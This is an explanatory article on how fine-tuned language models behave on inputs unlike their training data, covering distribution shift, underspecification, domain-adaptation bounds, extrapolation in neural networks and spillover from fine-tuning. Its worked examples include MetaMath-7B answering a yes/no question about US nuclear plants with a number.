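# Fine-Tuned Models Outside Their Training Data: Undetermined Behaviour and Domain Checks

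## What counts as outside a fine-tuned model's training data?

Developers usually build a specialised language model in two stages. Pretraining fits a large neural network to a very large amount of general text. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal documents, medical questions or school mathematics. The finished model still replies to text that looks nothing like these examples. Machine-learning researchers call such text out-of-distribution (OOD). They study what determines the model's reply to it, and whether a separate check can detect it before anyone relies on the reply.

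MetaMath-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model for school mathematics from 2023, gives a harmless example. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, asked it whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. The right answer is yes. Its output began with the claim that 30 of the 50 states have such plants. It then divided 30 by 50 to get 60%, took 60% of 50 to get back to 30, and concluded that the country has 30 nuclear power plants, ending with "The answer is: 30".

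The opening fact was correct. In *Twelve U.S. states generate more than 30% of their electricity from nuclear* (2020), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counted 30 states with operating commercial nuclear plants. The conclusion was false, because EIA's *How many nuclear power plants are in the United States* lists 54 plants in 28 states as of March 2026. The question also called for a yes or no, not a number. It comes from a collection of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, described in *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019). A related question in that collection, about nuclear plants in Michigan, is labelled "yes".

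Zhang and colleagues give another example of failure, in which the model answered a reading-comprehension question about who offered a man his daughter by repeating one pointless sentence about the daughter over and over. On a word problem about selling duck eggs, the model reasoned correctly to $18. These transcripts were picked for illustration, so they show what can happen but are little evidence of how often it does.

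The fine-tuning data make the odd behaviour less surprising. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMath*, started from about 15,000 training problems in two public collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems). They expanded these to 395,000 question-answer pairs, partly by having GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, reword questions and write extra solutions. In other variants, they hid a number in the question, gave the final answer and asked for the hidden number. Every pair was a mathematics problem with a worked solution. Fine-tuning raised the 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 14.6%, the score of the base Llama 2 model, to 66.5%.

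### Distributions, supports and shifts

A training set is a sample from a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible input. For MetaMath, the distribution is over all the problems the recipe above could have generated, each with its own probability. The support of a distribution p is the set of inputs x for which p(x) > 0. An input outside the support could not have appeared in the training set, however many examples the developers had collected.

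This definition is hard to apply to text. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced MetaMath's rewordings by random sampling, and a sampled language model can in principle produce nearly any sentence. Strictly, then, the support of MetaMath's data includes a great deal of text that isn't mathematics. A working check therefore has to treat text as outside the data when it is sufficiently improbable, even if the model could have produced it.

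Test data can differ from training data in more than one way. Write x for an input and y for its correct output. The joint distribution splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x): how often each input occurs, and which output goes with it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a 2022 taxonomy of such experiments, sorts the differences by factor:

- Covariate shift changes p(x) and leaves p(y|x) alone. A word problem full of typing errors is a new kind of input, but its answer is what it always was.
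- Label shift, which other authors call concept shift, changes p(y|x) while p(x) stays put. The phrase "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.
- Full shift changes both.

Research on image classifiers adds semantic shift, in which test inputs belong to classes absent from training. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formalizes this as training and test sets that share no labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes, using a driving system as an example. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no category for it, while night is a covariate shift because the categories are familiar and only their appearance has changed.

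Which of these counts as OOD is partly a matter of choice. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the common convention in image work and reserves the label for semantic shift. A known object in bad light stays in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle it. In *OpenOOD*, a widely used benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that the application has to define the distribution, and that detection should identify inputs to which the model cannot or should not generalise. Whoever runs the system decides where it should not generalise. For example, a mathematics tutor should accept a misspelled problem, but the data cannot determine whether it should accept a question about income tax, which also involves percentages.

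Yang and colleagues also give the usual distinction between near and far OOD. Near-OOD inputs differ from the training data in meaning or class but share its style, while far-OOD inputs also differ visibly in style. The small greyscale clothing pictures in FashionMNIST are near OOD for a model trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, but far OOD for one trained on CIFAR-10's colour photographs of objects. So whether a dataset is near or far OOD depends on the training data.

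Zhang and colleagues made near-OOD tests for text by splitting one dataset. They held out weather queries and restaurant bookings from a set of requests to a voice assistant, and treated the remaining request types as the domain. For far-OOD tests, they paired two unrelated datasets.

The distinction between near and far inputs becomes less clear as the training set broadens. ImageNet, a standard image collection, has 1,000 varied classes, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) acknowledges that label meanings don't clearly separate near from far inputs for it. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the ImageNet split is instead based on how hard the inputs are to detect, so it is somewhat circular to report that detectors do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD images.

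### Two reference sets

An image classifier trained from scratch has one training distribution. A fine-tuned language model has two, and they differ enormously in size. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the pretraining corpus of MetaMath's base model as 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from public sources. Against that stand 395,000 mathematics problems. An input can be foreign to either set, to both or to neither:

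| | Probably common in pretraining | Probably rare in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Like the fine-tuning set** | A word problem about selling eggs | A word problem run backwards, with the total given and a price hidden |
| **Unlike the fine-tuning set** | "Are there nuclear power plants in the US?" | The same question in an invented cipher |

The nuclear question belongs in the lower left cell. The fact about 30 states almost certainly came from pretraining, since school mathematics does not teach it, while the arithmetic and the closing formula resemble the fine-tuning data. Calling this question "OOD" is ambiguous unless the reference set is named, because the question is unlike the mathematics problems but ordinary for Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a base model requires rethinking what "in-distribution" means. The 2022 taxonomy handles the ambiguity by recording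 a "locus" for each experiment, which is the pair of datasets between which the shift occurs. Here, OOD means unlike the fine-tuning set unless another set is named.

That default is practical because a developer can read through a fine-tuning set, but hardly anyone can say what a pretraining corpus left out. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the shortage of OOD research on large models to this difficulty. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) got around it by training a model from scratch, character by character, on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then feeding it stories with typos. The researchers needed such a toy setting to be fairly confident that an input was unlike anything the model had processed.

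Broad pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs, up to a point. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that language models tolerate mild covariate shift but can degrade abruptly when the text moves to another language or to highly specialised jargon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. MetaMath's reply fits that description fairly well, since it handled the topic without trouble but the question required a different kind of answer.

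### What "undefined" means here

People sometimes say that a model's behaviour outside its training data is undefined. The word invites at least two wrong ideas.

A language model produces output even when the input is outside its training data. It has no equivalent of the error a calculator shows on division by zero. For any text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding program picks a token and repeats the step. A refusal is also a string of tokens, and the model is likely to produce one only if training has made it likely.

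The other wrong idea, or usually wrong, is that the output is random. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. For each test set they trained a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data, and took that model's success as a measure of how foreign the set was. Then they measured how far the main network's predictions lay from one fixed prediction, the "optimal constant solution":

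f* = the single value f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here L is the training loss, and the sum runs over the N training labels yᵢ. This constant is the best guess one can make without seeing the input. If 70% of the training reviews are positive, the constant is "70% positive" for every review. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards this constant.

Kang and colleagues propose that foreign inputs match the network's learned weights poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's constant terms, which happen to lie close to the optimal constant. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause an error. It also concerns networks that output a class or a number, under covariate shift, so it can't be used to predict what a text generator will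 write about nuclear power. Still, it is strong evidence against equating "foreign" with "random". MetaMath's reply was not random either, since it was a tidy worked solution, though to a problem nobody had set.

Calling the output "undefined" is defensible if it means that the fine-tuning data do not determine it, although something else does. Yu and colleagues trained MetaMath by maximising Σ log P(r | q; θ), the log-probability that a model with parameters θ gives to each worked solution r after its question q, summed over the fine-tuning set. The nuclear question adds no term to that sum. Two models that behave identically on all 395,000 problems therefore receive the same training score, even if one answers "yes" about nuclear plants and the other answers "30". This condition, in which many models fit the data equally well but differ elsewhere, is called underspecification.

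### Scores, thresholds and error rates

If the training examples don't determine how the model behaves on some inputs, a developer can try to keep it from handling the ones where this matters. A guard, or domain check, computes a score s for how well the input fits the domain and compares it with a threshold τ chosen in advance. The system proceeds if s ≥ τ. Otherwise it abstains, by refusing or by passing the case to a person or a safer fallback.

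The score can also apply to the model's output. Zhang and colleagues found that short questions contain too little information to judge alone, so they had the model draft an answer first. They then scored the text with a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its base model assign to it.

A domain check measures how foreign an input is to the model, which is different from whether the model will get it wrong. MetaMath-7B gets about a third of GSM8K wrong, and those problems are inside its domain, so a perfect domain check would accept all of them.

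Ten invented inputs to a mathematics model are enough to define the usual measures. Their scores are also invented, and a higher score means a better fit to the domain.

| Input | In the domain? | Score s |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs sold at a market | yes | 0.95 |
| Cost of five packs of beef | yes | 0.90 |
| Area of a triangle | yes | 0.80 |
| Price after a discount | yes | 0.70 |
| How many states have nuclear plants? | no | 0.60 |
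| Are there nuclear plants in the US? | no | 0.50 |
| Number puzzle in unusual notation | yes | 0.40 |
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | no | 0.30 |
| Translate a sentence into French | no | 0.20 |
| Write a poem about rain | no | 0.10 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector rates a random OOD input as more foreign than a random in-distribution one. Five inputs of each kind make 25 pairs. The detector orders all but two correctly, because the number puzzle scores below both nuclear questions, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1 (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a deployed system has to use one.

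FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, fixes a threshold, but papers differ on which class is "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats in-distribution inputs as positive. It sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them, and its FPR95 is a miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD inputs as positive and sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of them. Its FPR95 is therefore a false-alarm rate, the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags.

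With only five inputs per class, 95% rounds up to all five. To accept every mathematics problem, τ must drop to 0.40, where the detector also accepts two of the five foreign questions, giving an FPR95 of 40%. To catch every foreign question, τ must rise above 0.60, say to 0.65, where the detector wrongly rejects one of the five mathematics problems, giving an FPR95 of 20%. The detector and its scores are the same in both cases, so an FPR95 is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

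Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system does not abstain. At τ = 0.40, it accepts seven of the ten inputs (70% coverage), two of which are foreign. At τ = 0.65, coverage falls to 40% and it accepts no foreign inputs.

Unlike AUROC and FPR95, coverage depends on the mix of inputs, and foreign inputs rarely make up half of real traffic. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are foreign and the detector makes errors at the same rates as before. The lower threshold accepts all 990 mathematics problems and 4 of the foreign questions. The higher threshold rejects those 4 too, but also 198 mathematics problems.

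## Why does the training data leave behaviour elsewhere undetermined?

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, which is an average over the training examples:

L(f) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, ℓ measures the error on a single example, and the sum runs over the N training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). As with MetaMath's training score, inputs outside the training set add no term to the sum, so models that differ only on those inputs have the same loss. Extra training examples or a held-out test set from the same distribution can't distinguish models that differ only outside its support, because all of those examples fall inside it.

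Suppose every training input lies between 0 and 1, and the target is y = x. Two candidate models are:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = x − 5 max(0, x − 1)

For any x up to 1, the term max(0, x − 1) is zero, so g(x) = x. Both models fit perfectly, even with infinitely many examples. At x = 3, however, f gives 3 and g gives 3 − 5 × 2 = −7.

Most people would pick f because it is simpler. That preference is sensible, but it doesn't come from the examples. The output at 3 also depends on which models the developer allows. If only straight lines y = ax + b were possible, two different training points would fix a and b, and the output at 3 would have to be 3. Neural networks are much more flexible, and even a small one can compute either f or g.

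Real candidates rarely agree exactly on the training range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit for candidates that nearly agree. If two functions differ by ε (root mean square) over the training range, and n examples carry normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, then for at least one of the two functions, any procedure for identifying the true function from these examples is right with a probability of at most Φ(√n ε / 2σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. For f and g, ε is zero, so the limit is Φ(0) = ½ however large n is. With ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and 100 examples, the limit is 52%. With a million examples it is practically 100%, which is no real constraint. Enough data can separate candidates that differ slightly inside the training range, but no amount can separate candidates that differ only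 outside it.

### Many models with the same test score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) formally define the general condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Let F be the class of models that a training pipeline can choose from, and P the training distribution. The risk of a model f is R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], its expected loss on a new pair (X, Y) from P. F* is the subset of F whose members have about the same, nearly optimal risk. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This is a problem when those members behave differently on another distribution, because testing on data from P can't distinguish them.

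The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. But in the model, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits to the same early data whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

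Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the real task. In one example of such a conflict, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions in an image collection, so a classifier scored better by using the ink. Every well-trained model should learn to do the same. With underspecification, models from the same pipeline should instead fail differently, which a developer can test by training repeatedly.

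D'Amour and colleagues did this with image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet with identical settings except for the random seed, which controls the initial weights and other random choices. They also fine-tuned one pretrained checkpoint of a larger network, BiT, 30 times with different seeds and ways of setting the initial values. They tested all the models on ImageNet pictures corrupted at the highest severity and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

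| Test | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 fine-tuned BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' accuracy varies about twenty times more on pixelated images than on the standard test, and underspecification explains this spread. It doesn't explain the fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7%, which is common to all the models. The BiT results are more relevant to fine-tuning because those models share their pretraining and differ only in their fine-tuning runs. Their spread is smaller than that of the ResNet-50 models on some tests but larger on the contrast test.

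Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual inputs. Two ResNet-50 models gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of standard images from the same classes. Part of that increase is probably due to lower accuracy on ObjectNet, since models that make more errors have more ways to disagree.

The same happened with text. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. Across the 100 models, correlation with human scores stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for professions and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

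*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) proposes to measure a task's degree of underspecification as the ratio vol(H′)/vol(H). H contains every model that the architecture can express, and H′ is its largest subset whose members all have low training and validation error but almost always differ from one another on out-of-distribution inputs. Taken literally, the requirement that all members differ is too strict for the two-class tasks the measure is defined for, because at least two of any three models must give the same answer on each input.

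Researchers have counted how many models they can train that fit the same data in distinct ways. One training penalty makes the models differ, so that a small input change that strongly affects one has little effect on the others. Another keeps the models sensitive only to changes that occur in natural images. For questions about photographs, the researchers obtained three models that gave the same answers on most training and validation examples but relied on different parts of the picture.

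Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, we can't use accuracy on the training distribution to select the best model for out-of-distribution inputs. The seed experiment mostly supports this conclusion. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's standard accuracy and its accuracy on corrupted images, though the correlation was moderate (0.47) for BiT on ObjectNet.

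### Why the standard bound promises little

Learning theory does offer an upper limit on the error in a new domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a two-class classifier h from a class H, which a developer trains on a source domain S and uses on a target domain T. Their bound is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

On the left is the error rate on the target. The terms on the right are:

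- ε_S(h), the error rate on the source, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.
- d(S, T), the divergence between the domains. For any two classifiers in H, compare how often they disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates. Estimating it takes only unlabelled inputs.
- λ, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, and training on the source alone can't be expected to find a good one for the target.

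Estimating d from m unlabelled inputs per domain adds a sampling term, 4√((2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m), to the bound, which then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible H is.

If the supports don't overlap, a flexible H contains two classifiers that, much like f and g, agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. Their disagreement rates are 0 and 1, so d = 2 and half of it is 1. The bound then limits the target error only to 100% plus the bound's other terms, which is true of any classifier.

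A less flexible H makes d smaller but can make λ larger. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, place finely spaced points on a line and assign them alternately to the source, where every label is 0, and the target, where every label is 1. H contains only classifiers that switch from 1 to 0 at some threshold. Any interval contains almost the same share of the source points as of the target points, so d is close to zero. But no threshold can separate alternating points, so λ is close to 1. This is pure covariate shift, because each input's correct label is the same in both domains. Even so, a classifier with no source errors can get nearly every target point wrong.

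The same paper proves that a better algorithm can't solve the problem. Suppose a learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and the source and target distributions don't overlap. Two possible labellings can then agree on the source and be opposite on the target. The learner receives the same information under both, and its two error rates on the target add up to 1. Under at least one labelling, it will therefore be wrong on at least half the target at least half the time. This is a worst-case result, and real tasks are rarely this difficult, but you can't tell from the source data whether a particular task is.

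*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example of a failure that can't be detected without target labels. Inputs are points in a square, and the label is 1 in the upper half. Source points come only from the upper left and lower right quarters, so "left" predicts the label as well as "upper" does. Target points come from the other two quarters, where "left" is always wrong. A model that keeps only the horizontal coordinate has no source error, and that coordinate has the same distribution in source and target. The failure appears only in λ, the lowest combined source and target error that any classifier using that coordinate can reach, and computing λ requires target labels.

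Another common remedy is to weight each source example by p_T(x)/p_S(x), so that the training set resembles the target. This doesn't help where p_S(x) is zero, because there are no source examples there to weight.

### What settles the output instead

A trained network still gives a definite output at x = 3. Its architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the initial weights and any pretraining all help determine that output.

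Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied simple feedforward networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). The output of such a network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so far enough from the data it must follow a straight line. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions there, R², the share of variation that the line explains, was always above 0.99. They also proved that along any direction v from the origin,

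f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h as t → ∞

A further step of length h changes the output by a fixed slope β_v times h. The proof covers two-layer networks with squared loss, in an idealised regime of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. The paper's experiments showed the same pattern across different depths, widths and learning rates.

These networks therefore fail on most curved targets, such as quadratics and cosines. Linearity alone doesn't decide between f and g, because both are straight beyond x = 1, with slopes of 1 and −4. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the target is linear and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, a network in the idealised regime converges to the target everywhere as examples accumulate. Inputs from 0 to 1 cover only the positive direction, so this theorem doesn't apply to the example above. It would apply if the inputs ran from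 −1 to 1, and the output at 3 would then approach 3. But g also fits every example between −1 and 1, so the data would still leave the value at 3 open, and the training method would determine it.

Networks built from other units extrapolate differently. Networks of tanh units, which level off for large inputs, extrapolated a tanh target well but not other targets. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* against applying the ReLU result to the smooth units in common use. A single GELU unit, a smooth unit similar to ReLU, flattens out on one side, but a GELU network they measured diverged on both sides.

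If outputs grow along a straight line, a classifier should become ever more confident far from its training data, and Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReLU networks can do this. Kang and colleagues' finding that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar seems to contradict this, but the two results probably concern different kinds of distance. Xu and colleagues follow a ray along which the input grows without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly used blurred, noisy or restyled images, which are unusual but not large, and their theory applies only to inputs of limited size.

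Kang and colleagues also show that a developer can influence the constant through the loss. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the network ignores the image, its best estimate of the reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions moved towards these values and the system abstained more often. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because "abstain" is never the correct label in its training data. The two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, so a standard test would hardly have distinguished them.

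The drift doesn't always happen, though. When a network estimated age from photographs of faces, its predictions moved towards its constant if the pictures were blurry, but away from it if the pictures contained impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels). It predicted higher ages for noisier pictures, and Kang and colleagues suspect it treated rough texture as wrinkles.

Pretraining can also determine how a model continues a series. Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, on a polynomial that stays within about 1% of sin(x) between −π and π but diverges rapidly after π. The model was given the polynomial's values from that range and asked to forecast up to 3π. Its forecasts differed from the sine wave by 9.5% and from the polynomial that produced the data by 99.8%. It continued the series as a wave, presumably because its pretraining favoured periodic patterns.

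MetaMath's answer about nuclear plants likewise drew on what Llama 2 had already learned. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for every input, so it can also change answers unrelated to the fine-tuning examples. This effect is known as spillover.

Someone who knows the architecture, the loss and the pretraining can therefore sometimes predict well what a network will do outside its data, even though the training examples don't specify it. They may predict that the network will be wrong, as when a ReLU network trained on part of a parabola continues it in a straight line.

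### Assumptions that make the answer identifiable

Extrapolation is identifiable if the training distribution and some stated assumptions allow only one continuation beyond the training data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes neural networks' trouble with extrapolation to their weak assumptions about the process that generates the data. Recent theoretical work mostly consists of finding assumptions strong enough to make extrapolation identifiable.

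One option is to restrict the shape of the function. *ANGLE* (2026), which presents a method for predicting angles, assumes real analytic functions, meaning functions that equal their own Taylor series near every point. If two such functions agree on an interval, they agree on the whole connected domain. This excludes g, which has a corner at x = 1, and determines the value at x = 3. But the guarantee requires exact agreement. Both sin(x) and the polynomial from the TimesFM test are analytic, and they differ so little between −π and π that noise can hide the difference.

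Other work restricts how causes combine:

- *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) considers training data in which only one factor varies at a time, and asks when these determine the outcome of changing several together. Its results depend on a specific model of how the factors and the noise enter.
- *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) assumes that each intervention adds a shift to some hidden variables, in proportion to its strength. Data on two interventions then determine the effect of combining them, but not the effect of a third that was absent from training.
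- *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) assumes that as little as possible changes in the hidden variables between training and test. Its guarantee depends on how smooth the generating function is, how far the input lies outside the support and how much the shift affects the input.

Aguilar and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold: a representation of the inputs that suits the process, a class of models that can express the target in that representation, and enough data to determine the model. Their test on real planets shows that a suitable representation isn't enough on its own. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from the star and the star's mass. They trained on planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their star and tested on planets farther out. Given the logarithms, linear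 regression had an error of 4.2% on the near planets and 3.8% on the far ones. A neural network given the same inputs did about as well on the near planets (4.4%), but its error on the far ones was 61%.

Rocha and colleagues argue for a stricter condition, that a model generalises outside its data only if it computes a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is plausible as a condition for exact answers, but a developer may accept small errors. The size of the error seems to depend on how the representation is wrong. On an artificial periodic task, Aguilar and colleagues found that getting the frequency wrong by 10% raised the OOD error from 0.008 to 0.258, still well below the 0.554 of a model with no periodic features. On a related task with four linked inputs, supplying the correct features for only some of the inputs gave a larger error (0.50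 to 0.60) than supplying none (0.35).

A little data from just outside the training range can confirm that an assumption is right, which good performance within the range cannot do. In 300 trials with sin(x), Aguilar and colleagues compared two methods of choosing among periodic, polynomial and raw features. Using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training range, they selected periodic features in 81% of trials and polynomial features in the rest. Using validation on a strip just beyond the range, they selected periodic features every time. This works when the inputs lie on a line and the range has a clear end. It is much less clear what counts as "just outside" 395,000 mathematics problems, or which assumption would connect them to a question about power plants.

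## How does fine-tuning change outputs on inputs it never included?

Even a linear model with two weights can produce spillover. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose a developer wants the output at (1, 0) to rise by 1 and trains on that example alone. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input, so gradient descent can only move the weights along (1, 0), and it stops once it has added (1, 0) to them. The output at every other input then changes by x₁, so it rises by 10 at (10, 0) and stays the same at (0, 1).

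Fine-tuning changed the output for (10, 0), which is 9 units from the training example, but not the output for (0, 1), which is only about 1.4 units away. An input's output can change only if it depends on the weights that training moved.

### The spillover theorem

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a version of this for nonlinear models. Take a model with n weights and k outputs, and fine-tune it on m examples. For each input x, the Jacobian J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to all the weights. The Jacobians at the m examples span a subspace of the weight space with at most mk dimensions, called the fine-tuning tangent space. The theorem compares this subspace with an evaluation population, which can be any distribution of inputs the developer cares about. It needs three definitions:

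- Spillover is S = ½ E‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖², half the average squared change in the outputs over the population.
- The population tangent kernel is K = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)]. For a small weight change v, vᵀKv is approximately the average squared change in the population's outputs.
- The tangent-space overlap γ is given by γ² = min vᵀKv / ‖v‖², where the minimum runs over all nonzero v in the fine-tuning tangent space. If γ is positive, the population's outputs respond to every direction in that space.

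The bound is then:

S ≥ c (γ‖r₀‖ / ασ)²

The vector r₀ contains the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, so its length measures the size of the requested edit. The largest singular value of the stacked Jacobians, σ, limits how quickly the outputs on those examples can change as the weights move. The factor α scales the outputs and can be set to 1, and c is a constant.

The proof has four steps:

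1. To fit the examples, the weights must move by at least ‖r₀‖/(2ασ), because no direction changes those outputs fast enough for a shorter move to work.
2. Every gradient step is a combination of the Jacobians at the fine-tuning examples. These Jacobians change as the weights move, but only slightly if the movement is small. The part of the update outside the original tangent space is therefore at most proportional to ‖r₀‖², which is negligible for small edits.
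3. The rest of the update lies in the tangent space, where each unit of movement changes the population's outputs by at least γ (root mean square).
4. The model's curvature could cancel some of this change, but its contribution is also too small to matter.

In the linear example, ‖r₀‖, σ and α are all 1. For a population containing only (10, 0), γ is 10 and the spillover is ½ × 10² = 50. For a population containing only (0, 1), γ is 0, so the bound is consistent with unchanged outputs.

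The theorem assumes squared loss and gradient descent that fits the examples exactly. There must be far fewer examples than weights, the examples' Jacobians must be linearly independent, and all Jacobians must vary smoothly near the pretrained weights. The initial errors must also be small enough that the weights stay close to their starting values, which theorists call the lazy regime. The proof doesn't require a particular architecture or an infinitely wide network.

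Because γ depends on the least sensitive direction, the bound weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. The bound is also of little use for individual inputs. If a model has one output and at least two fine-tuning examples, then for any single foreign input, some direction in the tangent space leaves the output unchanged, so γ is zero for a population containing only that input. The theorem therefore can't explain how fine-tuning on 395,000 mathematics problems affected MetaMath's answer about nuclear plants. Spillover, which means any change in the outputs, including an improvement, can still occur when γ is zero because the bound is only a minimum.

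### Distance failed to predict spillover

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data in which each input was five vectors of 80 numbers. They pretrained small models on two populations, A and B, then fine-tuned them on a few inputs from A with altered labels and measured how much the outputs on B changed.

In one set of tests, inputs from populations A and B each lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the number of directions the two subspaces shared varied from zero to six. With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover in a linear model rose from 0.0026 when the subspaces shared no directions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In a small attention network, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. The average squared distance between an A input and a B input was the same throughout, so it can't explain these increases.

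In another set, A and B had the same centre but B had up to 80 times the variance. Spillover on B grew as its inputs spread farther from A. This is mostly the (10, 0) effect again, because in a linear model larger inputs have larger gradients. Distant inputs are therefore not necessarily safe from fine-tuning, which is a problem for guards based on similarity, but the result doesn't show that nearby inputs are safer.

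Penalising the attention network's weights for moving away from their pretrained values made them move much less, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large.

### From small models to language models

Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation still needs testing on large language models. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) comes fairly close to such a test by measuring how much a fine-tuning update overlaps with the weight directions that most affect a model's safety behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on seven datasets, ranging from school mathematics to deliberately harmful text. Under full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the overlap score separated dangerous datasets from safe ones, although all seven made the models at least somewhat more harmful.

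It is less clear whether real fine-tuning stays in the lazy regime. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tracked individual facts in models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters while training the models on new facts. For each tracked fact, they measured a margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. A linear approximation almost perfectly predicted how small weight changes would affect these margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on this approximation failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had validated the approximation.

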